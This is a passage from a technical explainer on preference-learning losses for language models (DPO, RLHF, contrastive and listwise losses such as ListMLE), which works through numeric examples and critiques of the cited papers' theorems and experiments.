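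This is the compromise that the objective specifies, because moving further from the reference policy would raise the KL penalty by more than it raised the reward. A developer who wants A to be more probable than B can lower β below 1/12. The result is also less alarming if A is longer than B, since a dozen extra tokens with a log-probability of −1 each are enough for a log-ratio of −12, even when the reference policy does not disfavor A's content.

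### Is the equivalence with reinforcement learning conditional?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* treats the same situation as a gap in DPO's theory. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the route that trains a policy against a separate reward model. The paper's central theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

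log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) > −(r_A − r_B) / β

where A is the preferred response. This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to give A the higher probability. The example with a ratio of −12 violates it, since −12 is less than −10. According to the paper, RLHF then settles on a policy that favours B, whereas DPO keeps increasing A's advantage relative to the reference policy. Along the way, the DPO policy can pass through a region where A has gained on B but is still behind. The loss falls there, the gradient weakens, and the policy may get stuck.

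The theorem does not hold as stated. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that substituting the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry formula is valid whichever response that policy favours. Whether the two methods have different optima depends on the labels. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, so that A wins 73.1% of the time, the average DPO loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap g of 1, as before. With β = 0.1, the log-probability ratio is then 10 above the reference policy's, which puts it at −2, the same as the RLHF optimum. The value of g that minimises the loss does not depend on the reference ratio, so no value of that ratio could make the two optima differ.

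Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general version. If the data contain the true proportion α of raters who prefer A, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, perfect training with either method gives

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

They place no condition on the reference policy. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) likewise finds that the gradient of the DPO loss is zero at the RLHF optimum under Bradley–Terry, but notes that a zero gradient alone does not prove a global minimum. For an idealised policy it does, because the loss is convex in g, although a real network's loss is not convex in its weights.

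### One fixed label per pair

Most data sets do not contain rater proportions. Chen and colleagues note that the great majority have a single rater or include only the aggregated verdict. RLHF and DPO disagree when every label on a pair favors A. RLHF with a true reward gap of 1 would stop at a ratio of −2, while DPO would keep raising the ratio past zero without limit, because its loss has no finite minimum in this case.

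But RLHF and DPO disagree just as much when the reference policy is favourable. With a reference ratio of +12, RLHF stops at 22 and DPO again has no stopping point. Half of the proof in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* is meant to show a difference between the two methods. It shifts a little probability from B to A at the RLHF optimum, which lowers the DPO loss, but this is true for any reference policy once the label is fixed. The other half assumes labels drawn from Bradley–Terry. The difference between the two cases therefore comes from the labels, and the condition on the reference policy has no effect on it.

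RLHF has the same problem if its reward model learns from the same single labels, because the reward gap that minimises that model's loss is also infinite. Chen and colleagues suggest fixing this by estimating the proportions better, for example by collecting more labels per pair.

The part of the argument that holds up is about where training stops in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that A overtakes B only when the DPO loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference policy's log-ratio in favour of B. For c = 12 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.263. The gradient weight at that point is 0.231, which is less than half its starting value but still large enough for the pair to affect training. For c = 47 with the same β, the loss and the weight both have to fall to about 0.009. Such a pair stops having much influence on training long before A overtakes B.

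Such pairs are common. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that the reference ratio in Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a standard deviation of 46.7 and that 45.5% of pairs violate the paper's condition at β = 0.1. That figure uses reward gaps averaging only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that raters split 50.5 to 49.5. With a more realistic gap of 1, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if the ratios are roughly normally distributed. Differences in length probably account for a good part of the spread in the ratios.

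### A constrained remedy

The paper's proposed fix, constrained preference optimisation, changes the RLHF objective by adding γ times the average log-probability ratio of preferred to rejected responses. This rewards the policy directly for putting the preferred response ahead. The resulting loss is DPO's with an extra margin subtracted from the implicit gap:

margin = γ · (1 / π_ref(A) + 1 / π_ref(B))

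The exact derivation has the optimal policy's probabilities in the denominators. The paper replaces them with the reference policy's, so that the margin stays constant during training. It proves that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response in every pair.

Taken literally, the margin is enormous. A response with a log-probability of −100 has 1/π_ref of about 2.7 × 10^43, yet the paper uses γ = 0.25. The experiments presumably used some rescaling, perhaps a per-token average, although the printed algorithm contains none. The remedy also gives up the original target by deliberately overriding the KL compromise, even on pairs where raters were nearly split.

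In the main experiment, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the constrained method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical queries, the win rates were 32.6% for the constrained method, 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence interval for the constrained method overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's.

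A second experiment tests the idea more directly. The researchers spoiled the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs:

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO win rate | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but with a different judge from the main experiment. The advantage of about 8 to 12 points is good evidence that DPO suffers from a bad reference policy. The comparison leaves out SimPO, the obvious rival because its loss has no reference term. Plain DPO with negative reference ratios set to zero, a change that only removes the negative margins, reached 23.9% on the original model, against 34.0% for the constrained method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to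 come from something other than removing negative margins.

### How often trained policies rank pairs correctly

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy compares implicit rewards instead, and it can be perfect while ranking accuracy is poor. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for four public models trained on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, on 1,000 examples from each of several data sets. Most models scored below 60%. The test was stricter for UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four responses in the right order. Random guessing would do this about 4% of the time.

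On one data set, AlpacaFarm, the researchers also used the formula with α to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would have achieved. The models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, while the median ideal accuracy, over a range of values for β, was 93% to 99%. Preferred responses are usually longer, which helps explain why the models scored below 50%. Averaging over tokens raised their accuracy only to 53% or 54%, so length was only part of the problem.

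To see why, the researchers trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In Pythia 2.8B, the model they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that the reference policy already ordered correctly. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own DPO model. In almost half of the training pairs with the right reward order, the preferred response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

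In newer measurements, ranking accuracy depends heavily on the test. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models with several losses. On the UltraFeedback data, the models trained with DPO and SimPO ranked 65% to 84% of in-distribution pairs correctly. On RM-Bench, which tests subtler differences, every model averaged below 60%. The DPO models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it had the worse style. The SimPO models ranked 18% to 24% correctly when the better response had the worse style, still far below chance. These models seem to have learned style much more thoroughly than substance, and neither definition of the reward prevents this.

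The comparison between losses is less certain than it looks from the figures. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by total probability and say that the score inside each loss nearly always has the same sign as the difference in total probability. This doesn't hold for SimPO when the responses differ in length, because SimPO uses the average per token. In the 100-token example above, A is ahead on the average but far behind on the total.

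A higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues tracked it alongside the win rate during DPO training. Both rose while the model stayed close to the reference policy, but once it moved further away, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they increased SimPO's margin, γ. Reward accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving, while the win rate rose at first and then declined.

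## One preferred response against several: contrastive losses

A rater who picks the best of several responses says more than a rater who compares two. DPO can use such a choice only after a developer has split it into pairs, but a *contrastive loss* uses it whole. Its ranking assumption is that the rater picks each response with its softmax probability. For a winner A and losers B and C:

P(A is chosen) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

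Economists call this rule *multinomial logit*. In the running example it gives A the familiar probability of 0.665.

Both arguments for Bradley–Terry extend to this rule. Luce's rule already covers sets of any size. In the Gumbel argument, the probability that the impressions of B and C both fall below t is exp(−(w_B + w_C) · exp(−t)), so B and C are equivalent to one opponent with weight w_B + w_C. That opponent's reward is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, and σ(2 − 1.313) is again 0.665.

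### The loss

Jin and colleagues derive the loss by dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A):

P(A is chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A) + exp(r_C − r_A))

Only reward gaps remain, so the implicit reward r̂ can replace r, as in DPO. The negative logarithm is then

loss = log(1 + exp(r̂_B − r̂_A) + exp(r̂_C − r̂_A))

With a single losing response, the formula is the DPO loss, and each additional losing response adds an exponential. With two losing responses, the loss starts at log 3 ≈ 1.099. At the true reward gaps, it is 0.408 when the rater picks A.

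Other researchers have arrived at the same formula. Chen, Tan and colleagues call it softmax-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* and use it to train a language model to name the next item from a user's history. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use it in *STAIF* to teach models to follow instructions with many constraints.

### Two wins that are not independent

A beats B with probability 0.731 and beats C with probability 0.881. If these events were independent, A would beat both with probability 0.644 rather than 0.665. They are dependent because the rater uses the same impression of A in both comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B probably has a favourable impression of A, which raises the probability that A also beats C from 0.881 to 0.910.

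The product 0.644 would be the correct probability that A beats both other responses if the person read A afresh for each comparison. With these rewards, such a person's choices would also form a cycle, in which no response beats both others, 12.7% of the time. The difference between the two rules grows as the list gets longer. Under the softmax rule, each of ten equally good responses is chosen as best with probability 0.1, but if its nine comparisons are independent, it wins them all with probability 1/512.

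A developer who splits the choice into "A over B" and "A over C" and adds the two DPO losses is multiplying the two pairwise probabilities. Given enough data from raters who follow the softmax rule, this summed loss has the same best solution as the contrastive loss. For example, if about 665 of 1,000 such raters pick A, 245 pick B and 90 pick C, the pair of A and B gets 665 labels favoring A and 245 favoring B. The log-odds are therefore about 1, which is the true reward gap, and the other two pairs also recover their true gaps. The two losses differ in how strongly each response affects training before the model reaches that solution.

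### The order of the losers

The contrastive probability is also the sum of the probabilities of all complete rankings that put A first. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated softmax choices, the order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486 and the order A, C, B has probability 0.665 × 0.269 = 0.179, which add up to 0.665. This holds for any number of losers, because once A is first, the probabilities of all orders of the rest add up to 1. Chen, Tan and colleagues derive their loss this way.

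The contrastive loss is therefore the right one when the rater only picked a winner. If the rater also ranked B above C, the loss discards that ranking.

### Sampled negatives: InfoNCE

The formula was already common in another field. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it as InfoNCE, a way to learn useful features from speech, images and text without labels. The model receives a context, such as a recording up to some moment, and several candidates for what comes next. One candidate is the real continuation, and the rest, called *negatives*, are random samples. The loss is the negative logarithm of the real continuation's softmax share.

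van den Oord and colleagues show that the exponentiated score is best when it is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), the probability of sample x in context c divided by its probability overall. The number of negatives makes no difference to this optimum. Such a score measures how well a sample fits its context, and nobody has judged the negatives to be worse. The definition in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) likewise draws the negatives independently of the matching pair, so some of them may fit just as well by accident.

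Papers on preference learning sometimes apply results about InfoNCE to losses that share its formula but not its assumptions. Hong and colleagues point out that their loss is mathematically equivalent to InfoNCE, and they justify using several negatives with a theorem about it. For N candidates, log N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and sample, and the bound tightens as N grows. The theorem assumes random negatives, so it doesn't cover theirs, which they build on purpose by having a model answer versions of the prompt with half of the subjective constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them inverted. A better reason is their finding that three negatives gave better results than one, although they trained each model only once.

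Softmax-DPO has the opposite problem, because its losers really are random, drawn from items the user did not choose. The user may never have seen them, so treating the data as a choice among all the candidates is a simplification made for convenience.

### Hard negatives

Write p_A, p_B and p_C for the softmax probabilities under the policy's current implicit rewards. Differentiating the loss gives

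∇loss = −β · [(1 − p_A) · ∇log π_θ(A) − p_B · ∇log π_θ(B) − p_C · ∇log π_θ(C)]

Training pushes A up with weight 1 − p_A and pushes each loser down with weight equal to its own softmax probability. When the gaps between the implicit rewards match the true reward gaps, the weights are 0.335 for A, 0.245 for B and 0.090 for C. B receives about 73% of the downward push, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that B beats C, because the split between B and C depends only on the gap between their rewards.

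At the start of training, B and C share the push equally because all implicit rewards are zero. The push becomes uneven as the rewards spread out. If one of nine losers has an implicit reward 3 higher than the other eight, it receives 72% of the push. Researchers call such a loser a *hard negative*.

The uneven push also changes the gaps between the losers' rewards. If A is preferred in every label, B's reward falls faster than C's whenever it is higher, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero if the rewards can move freely. The gap can settle at its true value only if B is sometimes preferred.

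Chen, Tan and colleagues consider the extra weight on hard negatives a strength of the loss, and describe hard negatives as the items the model is more likely to recommend. That description is true only if the reference policy gives all items roughly equal probability, because the implicit reward is relative to that policy.

There is good evidence that hard negatives are useful training data. Van den Oord and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify 41 speech sounds from the learned features. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, but fell to 57.3% when the researchers excluded negatives from the current recording. When the negatives came from the same speaker, accuracy was 64.6% even with that exclusion. Presumably a model that only has to reject other people's voices can succeed by recognising the voice, without learning much about the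 speech sounds.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a correct solution as the winner and one of four kinds of loser:

- a random response unrelated to the problem
- a response to a related problem
- a wrong solution sampled at high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random
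- a wrong solution sampled at a lower temperature

Each kind gave a better model than the one before it. In a separate test on general questions, lowering the temperature helped until the responses became too similar and performance fell. The mathematics experiment used the pairwise loss, so it supports choosing hard negatives but doesn't test whether softmax weighting is a good way to emphasise them.

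### A loser that is nearly as good

A wrong solution in mathematics is wrong however plausible it looks, but a rejected answer to an open-ended question can still be excellent. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, with a reward of 1.9, and the rater picks A. At the true rewards, D has a softmax probability of 0.376, so this excellent answer receives 64% of the downward push, compared with 26% for B and 10% for C.

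Pushing D down does no harm when many raters label each prompt, because D also wins 37.6% of the time and those labels push it back up, but a dataset with one label per prompt lacks that correction. The label often comes from a reward model that always picks the response it scores highest, and collecting it again would then give the same answer. If D is nearly a copy of A, the softmax rule itself is doubtful.

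Developers can reduce the problem when they build the lists. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and contrasted the best with the worst three. This keeps close runners-up out of the loss, but it also removes the hardest negatives. When they compared losses, they sampled only four responses and used the other three as negatives, including the runner-up.

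Another option is to limit how far training lowers the probability of rejected responses. *SLIME* (2026) argues that these responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them strongly can destroy valid syntax or reasoning patterns. Its loss adds a penalty when a token in a rejected response becomes extremely improbable, and a separate term that keeps the preferred response probable.

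### Several acceptable winners

Sometimes the data contain several winners with no order among them, as when a viewer gives five stars to several films. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that every winner outranks every loser. If A and B are winners and C is the loser, two rankings qualify. The order A, B, C has probability 0.486 and B, A, C has probability 0.216, for a total of 0.702.

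This sum has k! terms for k winners, or 2^k after some algebra, and Zhu and colleagues consider both too expensive. They replace it with a simpler probability. Draw k times from the softmax distribution, putting each response back after drawing it, and ask how likely it is that every winner appears exactly once:

k! · (product of p_i over the winners)

For A and B this is 2 × 0.665 × 0.245 = 0.326. Zhu and colleagues prove that this approximation never exceeds the exact probability, so its negative logarithm is an upper bound on the exact loss. They also prove that the exact probability is at most (1 + S_w / S_l)^(k − 1) times the approximation, where S_w and S_l are the total weights exp(r) of the winners and the losers. This bound is tightest when S_l is large relative to S_w. With one winner, the approximation is exact and gives the contrastive loss.

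The replacement favors equal rewards among the winners, an assumption that the data do not contain. Because it counts a repeated draw as a failure, it is highest when all winners have the same softmax probability. Its gradient lowers a winner's reward whenever that winner's probability exceeds 1/k. In the example, A's probability is 0.665, above one half, so training would lower A's reward even though A is a winner. Training on the exact probability would never do this, since a higher reward for A can only make it more likely that both winners beat C. For films that all have five stars, equal rewards are a reasonable guess. Mult-DPO beat both softmax-DPO and a sum of pairwise losses on all three of the paper's data sets.

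The exact sum may take less computation than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Ten winners need 2^10 = 1,024 terms, which take very little computation compared with running a language model on ten responses. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, compute exact sums for any partial order, meaning any consistent set of comparisons that may leave some pairs unranked. With eight responses per prompt, this added less than 0.1% to training time in their coding experiments.

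The comparisons come from automatic tests. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 beats one that passes only test 1, but neither is comparable with a program that passes only test 3. Three of the six possible rankings put the better of the two comparable programs ahead of the other. The probabilities of those three rankings add up to the sigmoid of the difference between those two programs' rewards, so the third program drops out of the loss. If the known comparisons are instead that A beats B and A beats C, the same method gives the contrastive loss.

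### Graded labels as a target distribution

When every response has a graded label, a developer can replace the single winner with a target distribution. The idea comes from ListNet, a method for search engines that *Learning to Rank* introduced in 2007. ListNet turns the labels into the probability that each item comes first and fits the softmax of the scores to it by *cross-entropy*:

loss = −(sum of target_i · log p_i over all responses i)

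This loss reduces to the contrastive loss when the target is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. With other targets, the gradient raises or lowers each response's score in proportion to the difference between its target and its current probability, so a good runner-up is no longer treated like every other losing response.

The result depends on how the labels become probabilities. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, divide each label by the total. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the softmax of the labels divided by a temperature α. For five stars for A, four for B and one for C, the targets and the reward gaps that minimise the loss are:

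| Conversion | A | B | C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all stars | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 1 | 3 |
| Softmax, α = 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 2 | 6 |
| Winner only (α near 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | no limit | not determined |

At the start of training, when each response has a probability of a third, the share-of-stars target raises B's probability and the softmax targets lower it. The star ratings alone can't determine which is right. Converting them into a target requires an assumption about how much reward a star represents, much as Bradley–Terry assumes how a share of the votes translates into reward.

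Chen, He and colleagues derive the softmax version without assuming a rater. Suppose a list holds one response drawn from the optimal policy and others drawn from the reference policy. Given the rewards, the probability that a particular response came from the optimal policy is the softmax of r/α, where α is the KL coefficient. As α approaches zero, this target distribution puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and for two responses the loss then becomes DPO's.

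Bruch and colleagues show that ListNet's loss bounds ranking quality when labels are binary, but not when they are graded. They start from the fact that the position of the one relevant item is at most 1 divided by its softmax probability, and they extend the argument to two standard ranking metrics. If a contrastive loss is below log 2, the preferred response has a softmax probability above one half, so it must have the highest implicit reward on that prompt, however many rejected responses there are.

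Under all these losses, as under DPO, the best response can still lose probability. Chen, He and colleagues propose a second loss, noise-contrastive alignment, to prevent this. It considers each response separately and asks whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference policy:

loss = −(sum over i of target_i · log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−r̂_i))

for K responses. The minimum is at r̂_i = log(K · target_i). With targets of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the implicit rewards are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. The best response always has a target of at least 1/K, so its implicit reward is never negative at the minimum, and its probability does not end up below the reference policy's.

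Chen, He and colleagues describe this as learning absolute rewards. It fixes the level of the implicit rewards, but the targets still come from a softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every label. Three answers rated 3, 2 and 1 produce the same loss as they would if rated 10, 9 and 8, and training raises the probability of the best answer in either case.

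## Ranking the whole list: ListMLE

The contrastive loss ignores the order of the losers, whereas ListMLE uses the complete ranking. Its ranking assumption is the Plackett–Luce model of repeated softmax choices: the rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one response is left. For m responses ranked from 1 to m:

P(1, 2, ..., m) = product over i from 1 to m of exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + ... + exp(r_m))

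The last factor is always 1. The running example has six possible rankings:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The correct order is the most probable one, yet raters who follow this model produce it slightly less than half the time.

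Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, connect the Plackett–Luce model to Luce's rule. It is the only distribution over rankings in which the odds of picking one response next rather than another do not depend on which other responses remain.

The model also assumes that raters pick the best response first, then the best of those remaining. If they instead eliminate the worst response first, choosing it by softmax on the negative rewards, and then the worst of the remaining two, the probability of the order A, C, B rises from 0.179 to 0.216. Both kinds of rater follow Bradley–Terry when they see only two responses, so votes on single pairs could not be used to distinguish them.

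### Sorting noisy impressions

The Gumbel argument for pairs extends to a rater who sorts a whole list by the impressions u_i = r_i + ε_i. John Yellott showed in 1977 that the resulting ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

A short proof turns the impressions into waiting times. Let T_i = exp(−u_i), so that the highest impression has the shortest time. The Gumbel formula gives

P(T_i > s) = exp(−w_i · s), with w_i = exp(r_i)

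This is the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate w_i. Among several such alarms, alarm i goes off first with probability w_i divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax. However long the alarms have run, the time left on each one still waiting has the same distribution as at the start. So after the first goes off, the next one follows a new softmax over the rest, and so on down the list.

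### Why the rest of the list does not matter

Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above B does not depend on which other responses are in the list. Li and colleagues prove this with the sorting argument. Removing a response does not change the other impressions, so the remaining responses keep their order. Their impressions are still independent Gumbel variables with the same rewards, so that order also follows Plackett–Luce, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when only two responses remain.

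The table confirms this, since the three rankings that place A before B have probabilities of 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731. A developer can therefore combine pairs, short lists and long lists in one data set and fit the same rewards to all of them.

Not every ranking model has this property. Li and colleagues give an example in which responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a fixed order, response 1 has no relation to any of them, and the rater picks one of the five compatible rankings at random. Response 1 then precedes response 2 with probability 1/5. If the rater sees only responses 1 and 2, the probability is 1/2. Thurstone's model with independent normal noise does have the property, by the same proof. The Gumbel distribution adds a simple formula for the probability of a whole ranking.

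The property fails if the developer uses the ranking to decide which responses to drop. Suppose raters rank A, B and C, and the developer keeps only the first and the last. If those two are A and C, the ranking was either A, B, C or C, B, A. The odds for A are 0.486 to 0.024, or about 20 to 1, whereas Bradley–Terry predicts 7.4 to 1. DPO would therefore fit a reward gap of 3 instead of 2. Keeping only the best and worst responses, as many researchers do, exaggerates the gaps whenever the ranking is noisy.

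### The loss and its policy version

*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) turned the Plackett–Luce model into a loss for search engines called ListMLE, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the observed ranking. For the order A, B, C, the loss is −log 0.486 ≈ 0.721 at the true rewards. It starts at log 6 ≈ 1.792 because the implicit rewards are zero when training begins, which makes all six rankings equally likely.

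The loss is convex in the scores, and computing it takes time proportional to the length of the list. Xia and colleagues also prove that it is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data, and under a condition on how the rankings vary, the scores that minimise it put the items in the most probable order. In a test on artificial lists of 15 items, ListMLE ranked 92% of the lists perfectly. ListNet first needs a rule for converting positions into scores, and it ranked between 77% and 92% of the lists perfectly, depending on the rule.

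Each factor in the probability is a softmax, so β · log Z(x) cancels from every one of them and the implicit reward can replace the reward:

loss = −(sum over i from 1 to m of log [exp(r̂_i) / (exp(r̂_i) + sum over j > i of exp(r̂_j))])

This is *listwise DPO*, and with two responses it is the ordinary DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues included it in their paper, but *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that they reported no experiments with it. Preference ranking optimisation (PRO), from 2024, makes the same ranking assumption, and *LiPO* classifies both methods as ListMLE.

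Jin and colleagues print a different denominator in their overview of losses. The second sum starts at j = i instead of j = i + 1, which counts the current response twice. This is probably a slip, because the assumption stated in their text and the proof just before its final step both have the correct form. With the extra term, no factor can exceed one half, and the probabilities of the possible rankings no longer add up to 1. The fitted rewards also change. If 73.1% of raters prefer A to B, the printed loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.76 instead of 1.

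### Where the training pressure falls

Yamashita and colleagues work out the gradient for each response. At every step in which a response is still available, training pushes its reward down by its softmax probability at that step. At the step where the rater picks it, training also pushes it up by 1. These are the net weights for the order A, B, C, before multiplying by β, with positive numbers for an upward push:

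| Loss | Implicit rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | All zero | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| ListMLE | All zero | 0.667 | 0.167 | −0.833 |
| Contrastive | True gaps | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| ListMLE | True gaps | 0.335 | 0.024 | −0.359 |

The contrastive loss pushes B down as a losing response, but ListMLE pushes it up slightly because B won the second choice. ListMLE's largest push is downward, on C, which lost both choices.

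On longer lists, training pushes the worst response down harder. With ten responses and all implicit rewards at zero, it pushes the best response up with weight 0.9 and the worst down with weight 1.93. The worst response loses nine successive choices, and the later ones add more to this weight because they are made among fewer responses. A developer who cares mainly about the best answer may not want the training signal to be strongest for the worst one.

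### An order for every pair

ListMLE needs a strict order throughout the list, even between responses that are equally good or equally bad. If we add a response E to the running example with a reward of 0, the same as C, the ranking A, B, C, E has probability 0.176. The third factor in that probability is one half because C and E have equal rewards. If the data set contains only this ranking, training still raises C's reward above E's, and no finite gap between them minimises the loss.

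Xia and colleagues met this problem in their own experiments on OHSUMED, a data set with 106 queries and 16,140 query–document pairs. It has only three grades of relevance, so a typical query has many ties. For each query, they picked one of the compatible orders at random. ListMLE still did better than the other two methods they tried. Their model was linear and had only 25 features, so it could memorise much less than a language model can. It could hardly memorise arbitrary orderings, so the errors probably averaged out over the queries.

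Liu and colleagues also object that the loss ignores graded labels. It treats three responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The difference would show up only across many independent rankings of the same responses, where the nearly equal ones would keep changing places, and a reward model usually supplies just one ranking per prompt.

### Stopping after the first few places

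A simple remedy is to ask only for the best k responses in order and leave the others unsorted. Tang and Feng give the probability of such a partial ranking as the product of the first k softmax factors. The negative logarithm of this probability is the contrastive loss when k = 1 and the ListMLE loss when k = m − 1.

If the rater names only A and then B from the list of four, the probability is 0.610 × 0.576 = 0.352. This is the sum over the two complete rankings that start with A and then B, each of which has probability 0.176. C and E stay in the denominators, so training still lowers both relative to A and B, but it no longer separates C from E based on a coin toss.

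Under this ranking assumption, Tang and Feng's results show no clear benefit from training on the best two responses instead of only the best one. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.7% for the best two and 48.1% for the best one, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 35.8% and 35.6%. Tang and Feng report that training on the best two generally works better, but that improvement came from a loss with a different choice rule. With that rule and five responses, training on the best four instead of the best two lowered the length-controlled win rate from 42.0% to 39.9%. They suggest that lower places are harder to judge, which would make longer rankings noisier. A reward model ranked the responses in these experiments, so any extra noise came from its scores rather than from human annotators.

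### Weighting the positions

A developer can also keep the whole ranking and give the early choices more weight. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2014) proposed this in *Position-Aware ListMLE* because plain ListMLE can give the worse model a lower loss. In their example, the best order of five documents is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. One scoring function swaps the first two documents, and the other reverses the last three. ListMLE gives the first function a loss of 3.21 and the second 4.72. But NDCG, a standard search metric that gives the most weight to the top of the list, scores the second function higher.

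The example doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the second function gets three pairs wrong and the first only one. But the running example shows the same thing with mistakes of equal size. A model's loss on the ranking A, B, C is 1.535 if it swaps the rewards of A and B, and 1.721 if it swaps those of B and C. ListMLE therefore gives the higher loss to the model that still ranks the best item, A, first.

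Lan and colleagues multiply the loss from the i-th choice by a weight that falls with i. In their experiments they used 2^(m − i) − 1, which gives weights of 3, 1 and 0 for three responses. In the running example, the loss becomes 4.35 for swapping A and B and 2.54 for swapping B and C, so the mistake at the top has the higher loss, as a developer would want. In the five-document example, however, the function with the wrong winner still has the lower loss, 27.8 against 29.2. The first weight would have to rise from 15 to more than 21 to change that. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the first weight must be far larger than the others.

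On two search collections with roughly 700 and 1,000 documents per query, the method improved NDCG over the first ten results slightly, by 0.95% and 0.54%. Each position's weight is about half the one before, so the first ten positions carry 99.9% of the total weight on lists of this length, which makes the method close to a top-10 loss in practice.

If rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the weights do not change which rewards are best, because each choice is a softmax choice and the true rewards are optimal for every one. The weights matter when the data are limited or the model cannot fit all the choices at once.

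### Leaving some pairs unranked

Truncation assumes that the rater can at least order the best few responses. A partial order drops that requirement, and its probability is again the sum over all complete rankings that agree with it. For A, B and C:

| What the data contain | Compatible rankings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A above B above C | 1 | 0.486 |
| A above B and C | 2 | 0.665 |
| A and B above C | 2 | 0.702 |
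| A above C | 3 | 0.881 |
| No comparison | 6 | 1 |

The top row gives ListMLE, the second gives the contrastive loss, and the fourth gives ordinary DPO. Calling two responses tied pulls their rewards together under Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's, whereas leaving them unranked sets no target for the gap between their rewards.

In their November 2026 work on comparing programs by the tests they pass, Yamashita and colleagues avoid going through every complete ranking. Eight programs have 40,320 possible orders, but the researchers build up the sum from smaller sets. Let F(S) be the probability that the programs in a set S come out in a compatible order. The next program in the ranking must be one that no other member of S outranks, so

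F(S) = sum over each such program i of (w_i / total weight of S) · F(S without i)

with F equal to 1 for the empty set. Eight programs have only 256 subsets, and each needs one calculation.

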